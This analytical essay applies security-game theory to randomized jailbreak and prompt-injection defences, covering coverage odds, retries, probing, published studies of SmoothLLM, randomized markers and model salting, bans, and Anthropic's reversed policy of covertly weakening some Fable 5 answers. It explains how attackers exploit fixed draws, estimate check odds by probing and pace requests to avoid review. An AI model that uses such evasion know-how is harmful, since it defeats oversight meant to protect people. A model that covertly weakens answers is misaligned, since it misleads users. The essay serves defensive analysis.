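A company that defends an AI model against jailbreaks has much the same problem as a police force with too few patrols. Running every safety check on every request would be slow and expensive, and the company doesn't know in advance which requests are attacks. If it chooses at random which checks to run, the terms of a security game translate as follows:

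| Security game | Jailbreak defence |
|---|---|
| Resource | Capacity to run one check, such as a filter on requests or a second model that reviews answers |
| Schedule | The kinds of attack that one check can catch |
| Target | A kind of attack or a kind of misuse |
| Pure strategy | The set of checks that run on one request, or one configuration of the whole system |
| Coverage probability | The chance that the relevant check runs |
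| Draw | The checks that actually run on this request |

Suppose the targets in the three-target game are three kinds of misuse, and the company can run only one specialized check per request. It runs each check a third of the time, so a jailbreak aimed at any one kind of misuse gets past the checks two times in three.

Real checks also miss some attacks. A check that runs half the time and catches 80% of the relevant attacks protects its target 40% of the time. The theorem still holds if this probability replaces coverage, as it did for sensors that may miss an intruder.

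The subset property usually holds for separate checks, because the company can switch off any one and leave the others running. If one filter catches several kinds of misuse, the company can program the system to ignore the filter's warnings about one kind. Attackers would find it easier to believe that software ignores a threat than that an air marshal does. However, a company may be unwilling to answer a request it has recognized as dangerous.

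A whole configuration of the model, such as a separately trained version, may resist several attacks at once, and the defender cannot switch off its resistance to just one of them. Randomizing over configurations can therefore break the equivalence between Stackelberg and Nash strategies, but commitment remains at least as useful and may become more so.

### Attackers who try again

The model gives the attacker one attack, but someone whose jailbreak fails can usually send another request. If each try passes with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* tries passes is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ:

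| Chance that one try passes | After 20 tries | After 100 tries | After 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

The formula applies to one attacker repeating one request, and it can mislead if *q* is an average over many requests. Suppose half of all harmful requests pass 20% of the time and the other half never pass. The average pass rate is 10%, for which the formula gives an 88% chance of success after 20 tries, but the true average is 49%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines this kind of averaging. For any single request, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially. The average success rate over requests of varying difficulty rises much more slowly, as experiments with repeated jailbreak attempts also found.

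A company can deny the attacker fresh draws by fixing one draw for each account. Whether this helps depends on how flexible he is. With three kinds of misuse and one check, his chances of success are:

| Tries | Fresh draw for each request | Fixed draw, attacker wants one kind of misuse | Fixed draw, any of the three will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.67 | 1 |

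If the defence is drawn at random once per account and then kept fixed, an attacker who wants one particular kind of misuse succeeds at once or never. An attacker who will settle for any kind can switch to another after a single refusal, and any gap he finds stays open. Nearly every attacker has this flexibility when the targets are different techniques for getting the same forbidden answer, so a fixed draw is then worse than a fresh draw for each attempt. An attacker can also get new draws by opening more accounts.

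A compromise is to change the configuration from time to time. *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (Li, Shen and Zheng, 2020) models this choice for computer systems in general. If the defender keeps a configuration for seven days and the attacker needs five days to break it, the attacker has two days to exploit it. Switching every four days would leave the attacker no time to do so, but each switch imposes a loss on the defender, which can depend on both the old and the new configuration.

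When the attacker can fail without penalty, retries undermine both the equivalence and the value of commitment. If the company draws afresh on each try and covers a target with probability *c*, the relevant check runs on all *n* tries with probability *c*ⁿ. The players' payoffs then no longer change in proportion to coverage, which the reweighting argument depends on. Commitment also stops influencing which target the attacker chooses, because with enough tries he is almost certain to succeed at any target the company sometimes leaves uncovered. The company may then do better to check for the worst kinds of misuse every time.

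Deterrence can still work against repeated attempts when failure carries a serious penalty. In the inspection game, checking slightly more than a quarter of the time makes the attacker lose on average from each attempt, so trying again doesn't help. But a ban is a weak penalty if the attacker can get around it by opening a new free account.

### What checks cost when nobody attacks

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks. A check that wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate requests will refuse about 10,000 of them to stop at most 100 attacks. Running the check on half of the requests halves both numbers.

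Error rates vary widely between checks. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) tested three classifiers meant to detect *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI system will read. One caught all 15 attacks but flagged 6 of 20 harmless inputs. Another missed one attack and flagged no harmless inputs, although 20 inputs are too few to show that its false-alarm rate is low enough for a large service. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compared six safeguards for AI systems that act in the physical world and found a consistent trade-off between protection, usability and efficiency.

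The company bears these costs whether or not anyone attacks, so they can break the equivalence, as in the earlier checking game, where an uncommitted defender stopped checking altogether. Commitment is still valuable, and may well be more so, because a company that sees few attacks is tempted to cut its checks, which commitment prevents.

### Attackers who differ and attackers who cooperate

Some people who try jailbreaks are curious, while others want help with fraud or weapons. They also differ in skill, so a technique that is easy for one may be too hard for another. The theory treats them as different attacker types, and with more than one type, the equivalence between Stackelberg and Nash strategies generally fails. The company still does at least as well by committing as by not committing, provided that the attackers act independently.

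Attackers often do not act independently, because they can share a jailbreak that works. Vörös points out in *Locking it down*, an article for the security company Sophos, that many businesses deploy the same few language models with little change. An attacker can therefore develop a jailbreak once and reuse it against all of them. When jailbreaks are shared or reused in this way, the total harm is no longer the sum of the harm from separate attacks, so the equivalence no longer holds and the value of commitment is hard to predict.

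### Learning the odds by sending requests

Attackers can learn a company's odds much faster than an airport's. Someone watching an airport sees one random draw of the patrol a night, while a program can send hundreds of requests in an hour. If the true pass rate is two thirds, about 340 requests are enough to estimate it to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 8,500 to within one point. Attackers who pool their results need fewer requests each.

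Li and colleagues assume that the defender announces her strategy. They argue that this loses no generality, because a persistent attacker would eventually learn the strategy by probing anyway.

Probing shows the attacker the odds without any announcement. Commitment requires that he know them, so probing undermines neither the equivalence nor the value of commitment. But he learns only what the responses reveal. A refusal might come from a filter or from the model itself, and he cannot see a check that silently flags his account for later review. His estimate also describes only past odds, which the company could change after he has made it.

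### What randomized safeguards have achieved

Most published experiments randomly alter the text of a request, vary how a program combines that text with its own instructions, or give each deployment a slightly different model, rather than randomizing which checks run. Chen, Guo and Yan (2024), in *FlexLLM*, proposed a moving-target defence of this kind for models that a business can access only through another company's API.

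The best-known way of altering the text is *SmoothLLM* (2023). It makes several copies of a request, changes random characters in each, and uses a vote among the model's responses to decide whether to refuse. Some jailbreaks rely on a precisely chosen string of characters, and the idea came from the finding that changing 10% of the characters in such a string could cut its success rate to below 1%.

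The original guarantee assumed that a jailbreak always fails once enough of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this with the weaker assumption that such a jailbreak rarely succeeds. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that string-based attacks designed against SmoothLLM were no stronger than ordinary ones.

SmoothLLM did worse against attacks written in fluent language. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, compared it with their own DR-Smoothing, which repairs each altered copy, for example by paraphrasing it, before the model reads it. They tested both with ready-made jailbreaks, developed against an undefended model, and with jailbreaks adapted to the defence. The table gives the success rate of one fluent attack method, in per cent:

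| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM, ready-made | SmoothLLM, adapted | DR-Smoothing, ready-made | DR-Smoothing, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98 | 52 | 60 | 20 | 22 |
| Llama-2 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 | 24 | 28 | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56 | 34 | 40 | 12 | 16 |

Adaptation helped the attacker only a little, but the researchers adapted only one attack method. A newer method succeeded 38% of the time against DR-Smoothing on Vicuna and 31% on GPT-3.5, even without adaptation. All four models tested are far weaker than the ones companies deploy in late 2026.

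Both defences also make the model worse at handling harmless requests. GPT-3.5 followed instructions correctly 63.2% of the time without a defence, 44.0% with SmoothLLM and 61.2% with DR-Smoothing. In a speed test, DR-Smoothing raised the running time from 0.7 seconds to 1.6 seconds with two copies and 7.7 seconds with ten.

With voting, an attacker gains much more from finding a stronger jailbreak than from repeating a weak one. Suppose a jailbreak gets through on 20% of the altered copies. If the company used one copy, at least one of 20 tries would succeed 99% of the time. With a vote among ten copies, a single try succeeds 0.6% of the time, and at least one of 20 tries succeeds 12% of the time. But a jailbreak that gets through on 60% of the copies wins the vote 63% of the time on a single try.

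The "guarantee" in the title has the same limit. Lin and colleagues prove that a vote among *N* copies refuses a jailbreak with probability at least 1 − ε if the model refuses each copy with probability at least

½ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2*N*)

With ten copies, the theorem guarantees a 95% chance of refusal only if the model refuses each copy at least about 89% of the time. With two copies, the required rate is above 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing, although the two-copy version did well against string-based attacks in tests. The theorem also doesn't rule out an attacker finding a jailbreak that the model refuses less often.

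Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence. On three models, most of the fixed defences they tested refused none of the 50 harmful requests, and the best refused 2%. SmoothLLM refused 62% to 68%.

They warn that this does not prove randomization works. Their attack improves a jailbreak step by step, and random changes make it hard to tell whether a step helped, so the attack may miss jailbreaks that exist. For one randomized detector, they could prove protection only against an average of 6.41 changed *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in added text, while the attack in their tests could choose 20.

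The model assumes that the attacker finds his best response. A company whose attackers cannot yet find theirs will see fewer successful attacks than the theory predicts, but it may lose that advantage when search methods improve. The equivalence theorem is unaffected, but if a company tries to steer the attacker towards a particular reply, he may not be able to work out what that reply is.

### Hidden markers and varied models

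Randomized layouts come closer to the hidden draw of a security game. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, place a user's text between two markers and tell the model to ignore any instructions inside them. For each request, the system picks the pair of markers at random from a list. The attacker may know the whole list, but he doesn't know which pair is in use. With *n* pairs, his chance of success is

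1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) · *p*

where *p* is the chance that an attack works even though he guessed wrong. With 100 pairs and *p* = 5%, this comes to 5.95%. If he can make 20 independent tries, it rises to 71%.

They ran 1,200 attack texts of 12 known kinds five times on each of four models. Between 1.8% and 8.2% of the attempts succeeded, depending on the model. They did not run the same texts without the defence, so the size of the improvement is unknown. They left adaptive attacks to future work.

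In this design, an attacker who gets the model to reveal a pair of markers can use that pair again when it comes up. Dorzhiev and Liu therefore generate a new pair for every request. One attack made the model reveal its markers in 47% of runs with the fixed list and in none with fresh markers. A direct request to repeat the markers worked every time in both versions, but the attacker can't reuse fresh markers in later requests.

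Fresh markers also cut the success rate of another attack from 88% to 38% on one model, but on a second model the change from 45% to 38% was not statistically significant. Unpredictability probably doesn't explain the larger fall. The attack texts were fixed in advance and no markers leaked in those runs, so the attacker wouldn't have known the markers even if they had stayed the same. A likelier cause is that the new markers are long and clearly labelled. An attacker who adapted to them might succeed more than 38% of the time.

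Vörös varies the model itself by retraining each copy slightly so that refusals correspond to a different pattern of internal activity. This "salting" reduced the success rate of 300 string-based jailbreaks that always worked on the original model to 2.75% on Llama-2 and 1.35% on Vicuna, with no measurable loss in general ability. Ordinary retraining or a changed system prompt only reduced the rate to between 40% and 60%.

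Salting addresses shared jailbreaks, and its results against reuse are strong. But the random draw is fixed for each deployment, and Vörös did not test attackers who develop a new jailbreak against the salted copy. Such attackers would be in the same position as the attacker who probes a single account.

Attacks adapted to a defence can succeed far more often than ready-made ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods tailored to each one. Most of the defences had originally been reported to hold attack success rates near zero, but most of the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. In a separate competition, more than 500 participants collectively broke every defence they faced. On a selected set of tasks, they succeeded every time, compared with 69% for an automated search.

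None of the 12 defences relied mainly on randomization, so these results do not refute the randomized designs. They do show that a low attack success rate is weak evidence for a defence when the attacker has not adapted to it. One of the 12 compares an AI agent's behaviour with its behaviour under a hidden substitute instruction. Attacks on it succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker knew the design and 76% when he didn't, so hiding the design helped but did not stop most attacks.

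### Who moves first in models of jailbreak defence

Several recent papers describe jailbreaks or prompt injection as a game, but few give the defender the kind of commitment studied in security games. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) comes closest in name. After the attacker's opening request, the defender leads each round by accepting, refusing or redirecting, and the attacker sees this response before he writes his next message. In the paper's example, redirecting avoids immediate harm but gives the attacker an opening for a follow-up.

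The defender in this model commits to an action the attacker can see, not to a mixed strategy whose outcome stays hidden. The payoffs are also zero-sum, because a jailbreak gives the attacker 1 and the defender −1, and every other outcome gives both of them 0. Committing to a mixed strategy in advance therefore could not help her. She also loses nothing by refusing a legitimate request, so she could get her best possible payoff by refusing everything. The experiments compare an AI model with and without the proposed defence, and do not test what commitment adds.

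*DataSentinel* (2025) also has the defender move first. It trains a detector of prompt injection by alternating between finding the attacks that best evade the current detector and improving the detector against them. This is a minimax problem, and the quality of its solution depends on the strength of the simulated attacker. Nasr and colleagues later evaded the detector in every case they tried, which suggests that the attacks used in training fell well short of a best response.

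Other models have no leader. In *CoER* (2026), an AI agent and an attacker take turns within a single task. The agent samples each action from its policy, and the attacker sees the agent's public record and his own earlier attempts before he plants more text. *Joint Optimization of Prompt Security and System Performance in Edge-Cloud LLM Systems* (2025) studies a defender who doesn't know whether a user is malicious and updates her beliefs as they interact. The paper looks for strategies that are best responses to each other. It also proves that mixed strategies do at least as well as pure ones, but only because a pure strategy is a special case of a mixed one.

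*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) takes almost the opposite approach to open commitment, which depends on the attacker believing the truth. Its defender misleads the attacker so that she can predict his attack and concentrate her defence on it. The paper proves that this improves her equilibrium payoff.

None of these papers measures the value of commitment. A direct test would run the same checks with the same probabilities against two groups of attackers. One group would know the probabilities and have good reason to believe the company cannot change them, while the other would know only that some checks run at random. The experiment would have to record which kinds of misuse each group attempts, how many people give up, and how often the attacks succeed.

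## What fixing or publishing a randomization policy does for a jailbreak defender

A company that randomizes its jailbreak checks has to decide whether to fix the odds and whether to publish them. Fixing them is nearly always sensible. Publishing them helps if attackers' goals differ from the outcomes the company most fears and if attackers can't try everything.

### One check per session

Suppose a company can run only one of two checks in each session with its model. One check stops requests for malware and the other stops requests for help with scams. The company loses 10 if it misses a malware request and 4 if it misses a scam request. Nobody loses anything when a request is blocked, and each attacker tries only one kind of request.

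If attackers gain exactly what the company loses, the company should run the malware check 5/7 of the time and the scam check 2/7 of the time. An attempt to get malware is then worth 10 × 2/7 = 20/7 to the attacker, the same as an attempt to get help with a scam (4 × 5/7). The company loses an average of 20/7, or about 2.86, per attack, whether or not it publishes the odds.

Now suppose that either kind of help is worth 6 to the attacker. The company should run each check half the time. If it keeps the odds secret, the attacker in equilibrium tries for malware with probability 2/7 and scams with probability 5/7, and the company still expects −20/7. If it publishes the odds and runs the malware check slightly more than half the time, the attacker chooses scams and the company expects about −2. Publishing the odds therefore cuts the company's expected loss by about 30%, with almost no change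 to how often it runs each check.

The same calculation for other attackers gives:

| Attacker's gain from malware, scams | Malware check runs | Company's payoff, odds unpublished | Company's payoff, odds published | Attack after publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 4 | 0.71 | −2.86 | −2.86 | either |
| 8, 4 | 0.67 | −2.86 | −2.67 | scams |
| 6, 6 | 0.50 | −2.86 | −2.00 | scams |
| 4, 8 | 0.33 | −2.86 | −1.33 | scams |
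| 20, 4 | 0.83 | −2.86 | −1.67 | malware |

The company's payoff without publication is the same in every row because the attacker's equilibrium mixture depends only on the company's losses. Publishing the policy gains the company nothing when both sides value malware at 2.5 times as much as scams. This fits the earlier limit on what commitment can add when interests are almost opposed. The gain grows as the attacker's ratio moves away from 2.5 in either direction. In the last row, the company steers attackers towards malware because it nearly always checks for malware.

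The top row probably describes an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible. It may not describe a criminal who wants money, since a scam can pay as well as malware while doing less harm. So a company has more to gain from steering profit-seekers than from steering saboteurs.

As in the three-target game, the company would be tempted to depart from its published odds, here by running the scam check every time, so attackers need a reason to believe those odds. Publishing the odds also adds little if attackers would have learned them by probing.

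### Attackers who try both kinds

Some attackers try both kinds of request in one session. Only one check is running, so one request always gets through. Publishing the odds doesn't change what these attackers do. If all attackers were like this, the company should always run the malware check and accept a loss of 4.

A mixed population is more realistic. Suppose the company can't tell the two sorts of attacker apart, and the ones who try only one kind gain 6 from either:

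| Share of attackers who try both | Company's payoff per attacker, odds unpublished | Odds published | Gain from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.86 | −2.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | −3.14 | −2.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | −3.43 | −3.00 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | −3.71 | −3.50 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 or more | −4.00 | −4.00 | 0 |

Above 40%, the company does best to run the malware check every time, so there is no randomization left to publish.

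The defender can recover some of the loss by checking suspicious accounts more heavily. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI applies stricter rules to accounts it assesses as higher risk, so that the model refuses a wider range of their cybersecurity requests, and its monitoring covers more of their history. In the example, the company might run both checks on an account once either check blocks a request. If an account is equally likely to start with either check, an attacker who tries both kinds of request would get something through half the time instead of every time. This only works if the attacker can't easily move to a new account.

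### Fixing the odds in private

A fixed policy is useful even if nobody outside the company knows it. Without one, staff may choose checks by habit, or a program may pick whichever is cheaper at the moment. Suppose the malware check runs by day and the scam check by night. Each check still runs half the time, but an attacker who notices the pattern can get through every time by asking for help with scams during the day or malware at night.

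A company with a fixed policy and a proper random draw can detect this kind of drift from its own records. Over 10,000 sessions, a fair half-and-half draw will select the malware check between about 4,900 and 5,100 times in 95% of cases. A count of 4,800 would be a clear sign that something had changed. The company should also compare the counts by hour and by type of user, since the day-and-night pattern would not show up in the total.

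Fixed rules also make testing more informative, because testers attack the same policy that customers will use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI reran known jailbreaks against the model and its safeguards together before release. For a randomized policy, the company would have to repeat each jailbreak many times, or force each possible draw in turn and weight the results by their probabilities. The second method needs fewer runs and measures the effect of rare draws more accurately.

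Publishing the policy puts some outside pressure on the company to follow it, but an internal log that the company actually reads can provide much of the same discipline.

### Audits, bans and referrals

In the earlier inspection game, the inspector caught the violator before he gained anything. A company that audits accounts after the model has answered is in a weaker position, because an attacker it catches still keeps the answer.

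If the answer is worth 6 to him and the audit costs him *L*, he is deterred only when the chance of an audit is above 6/*L*:

| Cost to the attacker of being caught | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | no rate is enough |
| 12 | 50% |
| 60 | 10% |
| 600 | 1% |

These rates assume that an audit always detects misuse. If audits detect it only half the time, the rates double. Announcing a 10% audit rate therefore does nothing to deter someone who can open a free account in a minute, but it may well deter a business customer whose products depend on the model.

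Companies are trying to make bans more severe. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes banning a user's other accounts and taking steps to stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal. The company also notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, which is a far heavier penalty than losing an account.

Bans can also slow down an attacker whom they don't deter. OpenAI writes in its system card that it worries less about one dangerous biology answer getting past one layer of defence, because it expects an attacker to need repeated help over many steps. If he needs ten answers, and the company blocks half of his attempts and bans the account each time, he can expect to lose about ten accounts.

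Anthropic has introduced a much smaller penalty. It charges for some refused requests "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards", according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The charge applies only where Anthropic's false alarms are rarest, which is in biology, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work on building frontier AI models. This restriction is sensible because an honest user pays for every false alarm. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a refused request of 1,000 tokens costs one cent. The 8,500 requests needed earlier to estimate a pass rate to within one percentage point would cost only $85, even if all were refused. The charge might discourage very large automated attacks, but not a careful attacker with a small budget.

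Attackers learn less from published enforcement figures than they would from an audit rate. Nimmo (2025), writing for OpenAI, said the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) covered further bans, including accounts linked to romance scams and to Chinese law enforcement. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company made 126,597 reports of child exploitation to the US clearing house for such reports in the first half of 2026. These figures show that enforcement happens, but attackers can't work out their own risk from them without knowing how many other cases went undetected.

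### What publication can cost

Publishing the odds can let attackers exploit a mistake in them. Suppose the company believes that malware and scams are equally valuable to attackers, and it publishes 50-50 odds. In fact, attackers gain what the company loses, which is 10 for a successful malware attack and 4 for a successful scam. Attackers who read the odds all choose malware, and the company loses 5 per attack on average. If attackers hadn't seen the odds and had played their equilibrium mixture, the company would have lost only 2.86 with the same policy.

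A cautious company could instead publish probabilities of 5/7 and 2/7, which hold its expected loss to 2.86 whichever kind of attack comes. Publishing half and half gives a lower expected loss only if the company is more than 5/7 (about 71%) sure that attackers value the two kinds equally. If it is less sure than that, it should publish 5/7 and 2/7 and give up the chance to steer attackers' choices.

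Keeping the odds secret protects a company from a mistake in them only until attackers discover it. If the company finds the mistake first, it can correct the odds quietly. A company that has published its odds must either keep a bad policy or break its promise. It could avoid this by committing to the published odds for a limited period, say three months, with a rule for revising them afterwards.

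Publishing the odds may also reveal the defender's capacity. If a company announces that it runs one of two checks on each session, chosen with equal probability, an attacker learns that it lacks the capacity to run both. If capacity varies from day to day, hiding it may help the company more than steering the attacker with published odds, as in the example with one patrol or two.

The last drawback is that publishing the policy saves attackers the work of learning it. This matters most for details they can't discover by probing, such as how many suspicious requests lead to a human review of the account. A patient attacker who knew that number could work just slowly enough to avoid review.

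### What companies and government testers disclose

None of the documents cited here from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gives a randomization rate, and government testers don't seem to have published one either. One likely reason is that the companies don't randomize their main checks. Anthropic runs its *classifiers*, separate AI systems that look for misuse, on every user request to Fable 5. OpenAI scans all conversations with a fast classifier and passes suspicious ones to a slower model, which can block the answer. They might still randomize later steps, such as choosing accounts for manual review, but neither company gives odds for those.

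In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new classifier after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The remaining cases are the classifier's errors and are not chosen at random, so this figure is not a randomization rate, though it can look like one. An attacker may be able to find out which requests the classifier misses.

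Companies are more open about which requests they try to block. In July 2026 Anthropic published a detailed list for cybersecurity. Its classifiers are meant to block all requests to develop malware and most requests to write software exploits. They are meant to allow many lower-risk tasks, such as scanning public systems, although Anthropic deliberately blocks a large fraction of these as a safety margin. The classifiers don't cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, though other safeguards may. Such a list can steer attackers as published odds can, because someone who knows that the company tries to block every request for malware has a reason to look for something less dangerous.

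Anthropic also announces changes to its safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported an 85% fall in the biology requests that Fable 5 hands to a weaker model. It explained that health questions are now easier to ask, while virology, toxicology and molecular design are still blocked. The announcement helps doctors and students, and it probably tells attackers little that they couldn't find out by asking.

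Google DeepMind publishes its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which sets out when it expects to need stronger safeguards, and releases its evaluation results and mitigation plans in public safety reports. In the report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company explains how it looked for ways the model could help people cause severe harm with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and acknowledges that the estimates of that harm are highly uncertain.

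OpenAI says the safeguards section of its Astra system card is a public summary of an internal report, which contains further details that might help attackers. The company doesn't publish the risk thresholds at which an account gets closer review, but it does list the possible consequences, from extra monitoring to a ban.

OpenAI gives its testers more information than the public gets. It told four private testing firms which stage of its safeguards had blocked each attack, and its own automated attackers had access to the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. The company argues that this makes the test harder than real attacks, because testers learn why an attack failed and can adapt. The four firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, though the company's own searches found some new ones, which it then took steps to block. OpenAI keeps the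 design secret but tests it as if attackers knew it, which resembles the use of Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography.

Government testers have a similar role. Anthropic has promised US government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with notice of significant jailbreaks. It reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were extremely strong. Anthropic's launch announcement disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute, in a brief round of testing, had made progress towards a *universal jailbreak*, one that works across many kinds of forbidden request. Both accounts come from Anthropic, which gave no technical details of the British finding.

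Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks, differ in their rules on secrecy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer five dangerous biology questions. Participants had to keep all prompts, answers and findings confidential. OpenAI (2026) later made the programme permanent and private, and doubled the reward. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find and asks only to coordinate the timing. That policy covers security flaws in general, so a particular jailbreak bounty may have stricter terms. Anthropic also sees value in secrecy, since its proposed jailbreak severity scale gives a technique the lowest score for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

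### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had to choose between visible and hidden safeguards when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It announced that Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, would answer requests flagged for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, or for attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities, and that users would be notified each time. The switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company said it aimed to make any remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

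A fourth safeguard worked without notifying users. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building frontier AI models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company had disclosed the policy in a 319-page document on the model's safety, but users couldn't tell which answers had been weakened.

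A police force that publishes its patrol odds but keeps tonight's patrol secret discloses a similar amount. But a hidden patrol doesn't harm honest travellers, while a researcher who gets a weakened answer may waste weeks on it. The police can also reveal the patrol the next morning, whereas Anthropic never told the user that the answer had been weakened.

After protests from researchers, Anthropic reversed the decision within two days. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Hidden safeguards could be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with few false alarms. Anthropic called this the wrong trade-off and apologized. Flagged requests in this category now go to a weaker model with a notice, as they do in the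 other categories.

### The case for openness

Users need to know when a safeguard has changed their answer. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly released models, told Anthropic's critics and supporters that losing access in an under-the-table way was appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, argued that the policy strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety to excuse monopolistic behaviour. A company that loses this argument will find it harder to get people to accept its other safeguards, including well-justified ones.

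Outside testers also need some openness about safeguards to measure what a model can do. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some testers also held back their private test questions because Anthropic had begun to keep all traffic for 30 days to help detect attacks. If safeguards are hidden, testers might record a weakened answer as the best the model can do.

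Openness can improve the defence, because a company that expects attackers to probe its safeguards can't rely on weaknesses staying unknown and has to build safeguards that survive probing. Publication is also the simplest way to steer and deter attackers.

### The case for withholding

The strongest practical argument for secrecy is that it can spare honest users from false alarms. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic warns that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust will mean more false alarms until the classifiers improve. Suppose a company has to raise its false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% to compensate. It will then refuse 9,000 more of every million legitimate requests. The interests of the people making those requests should count too, though they may never learn that a more secretive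 policy would have helped them.

Withholding also gives a company more time to respond. It can usually fix a newly discovered jailbreak faster than it can redesign a whole safeguard, provided that the details don't spread first. A company that withholds its odds or thresholds can still publish them later, whereas disclosure is hard to reverse because attackers will remember what they learned.

Publishing the policy may gain the company little against the worst attackers. Someone who wants to cause mass harm has interests almost opposed to the company's, so the company has little room to steer him, and a ban is a trivial penalty. A credible threat of arrest might still deter him, but the company can publicize that threat without revealing how it detects him.

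The strength of the arguments for and against disclosure depends on what is disclosed. The arguments for telling users that a weaker model has answered them are much stronger than those for publishing the threshold at which an account gets a manual review. A company that did randomize its checks could publish the odds of a check for attacks where it hopes to steer or deter people, and show the full policy only to testers. Government testers could then confirm that the checks run at the published rates, which is a different job from searching for jailbreaks.
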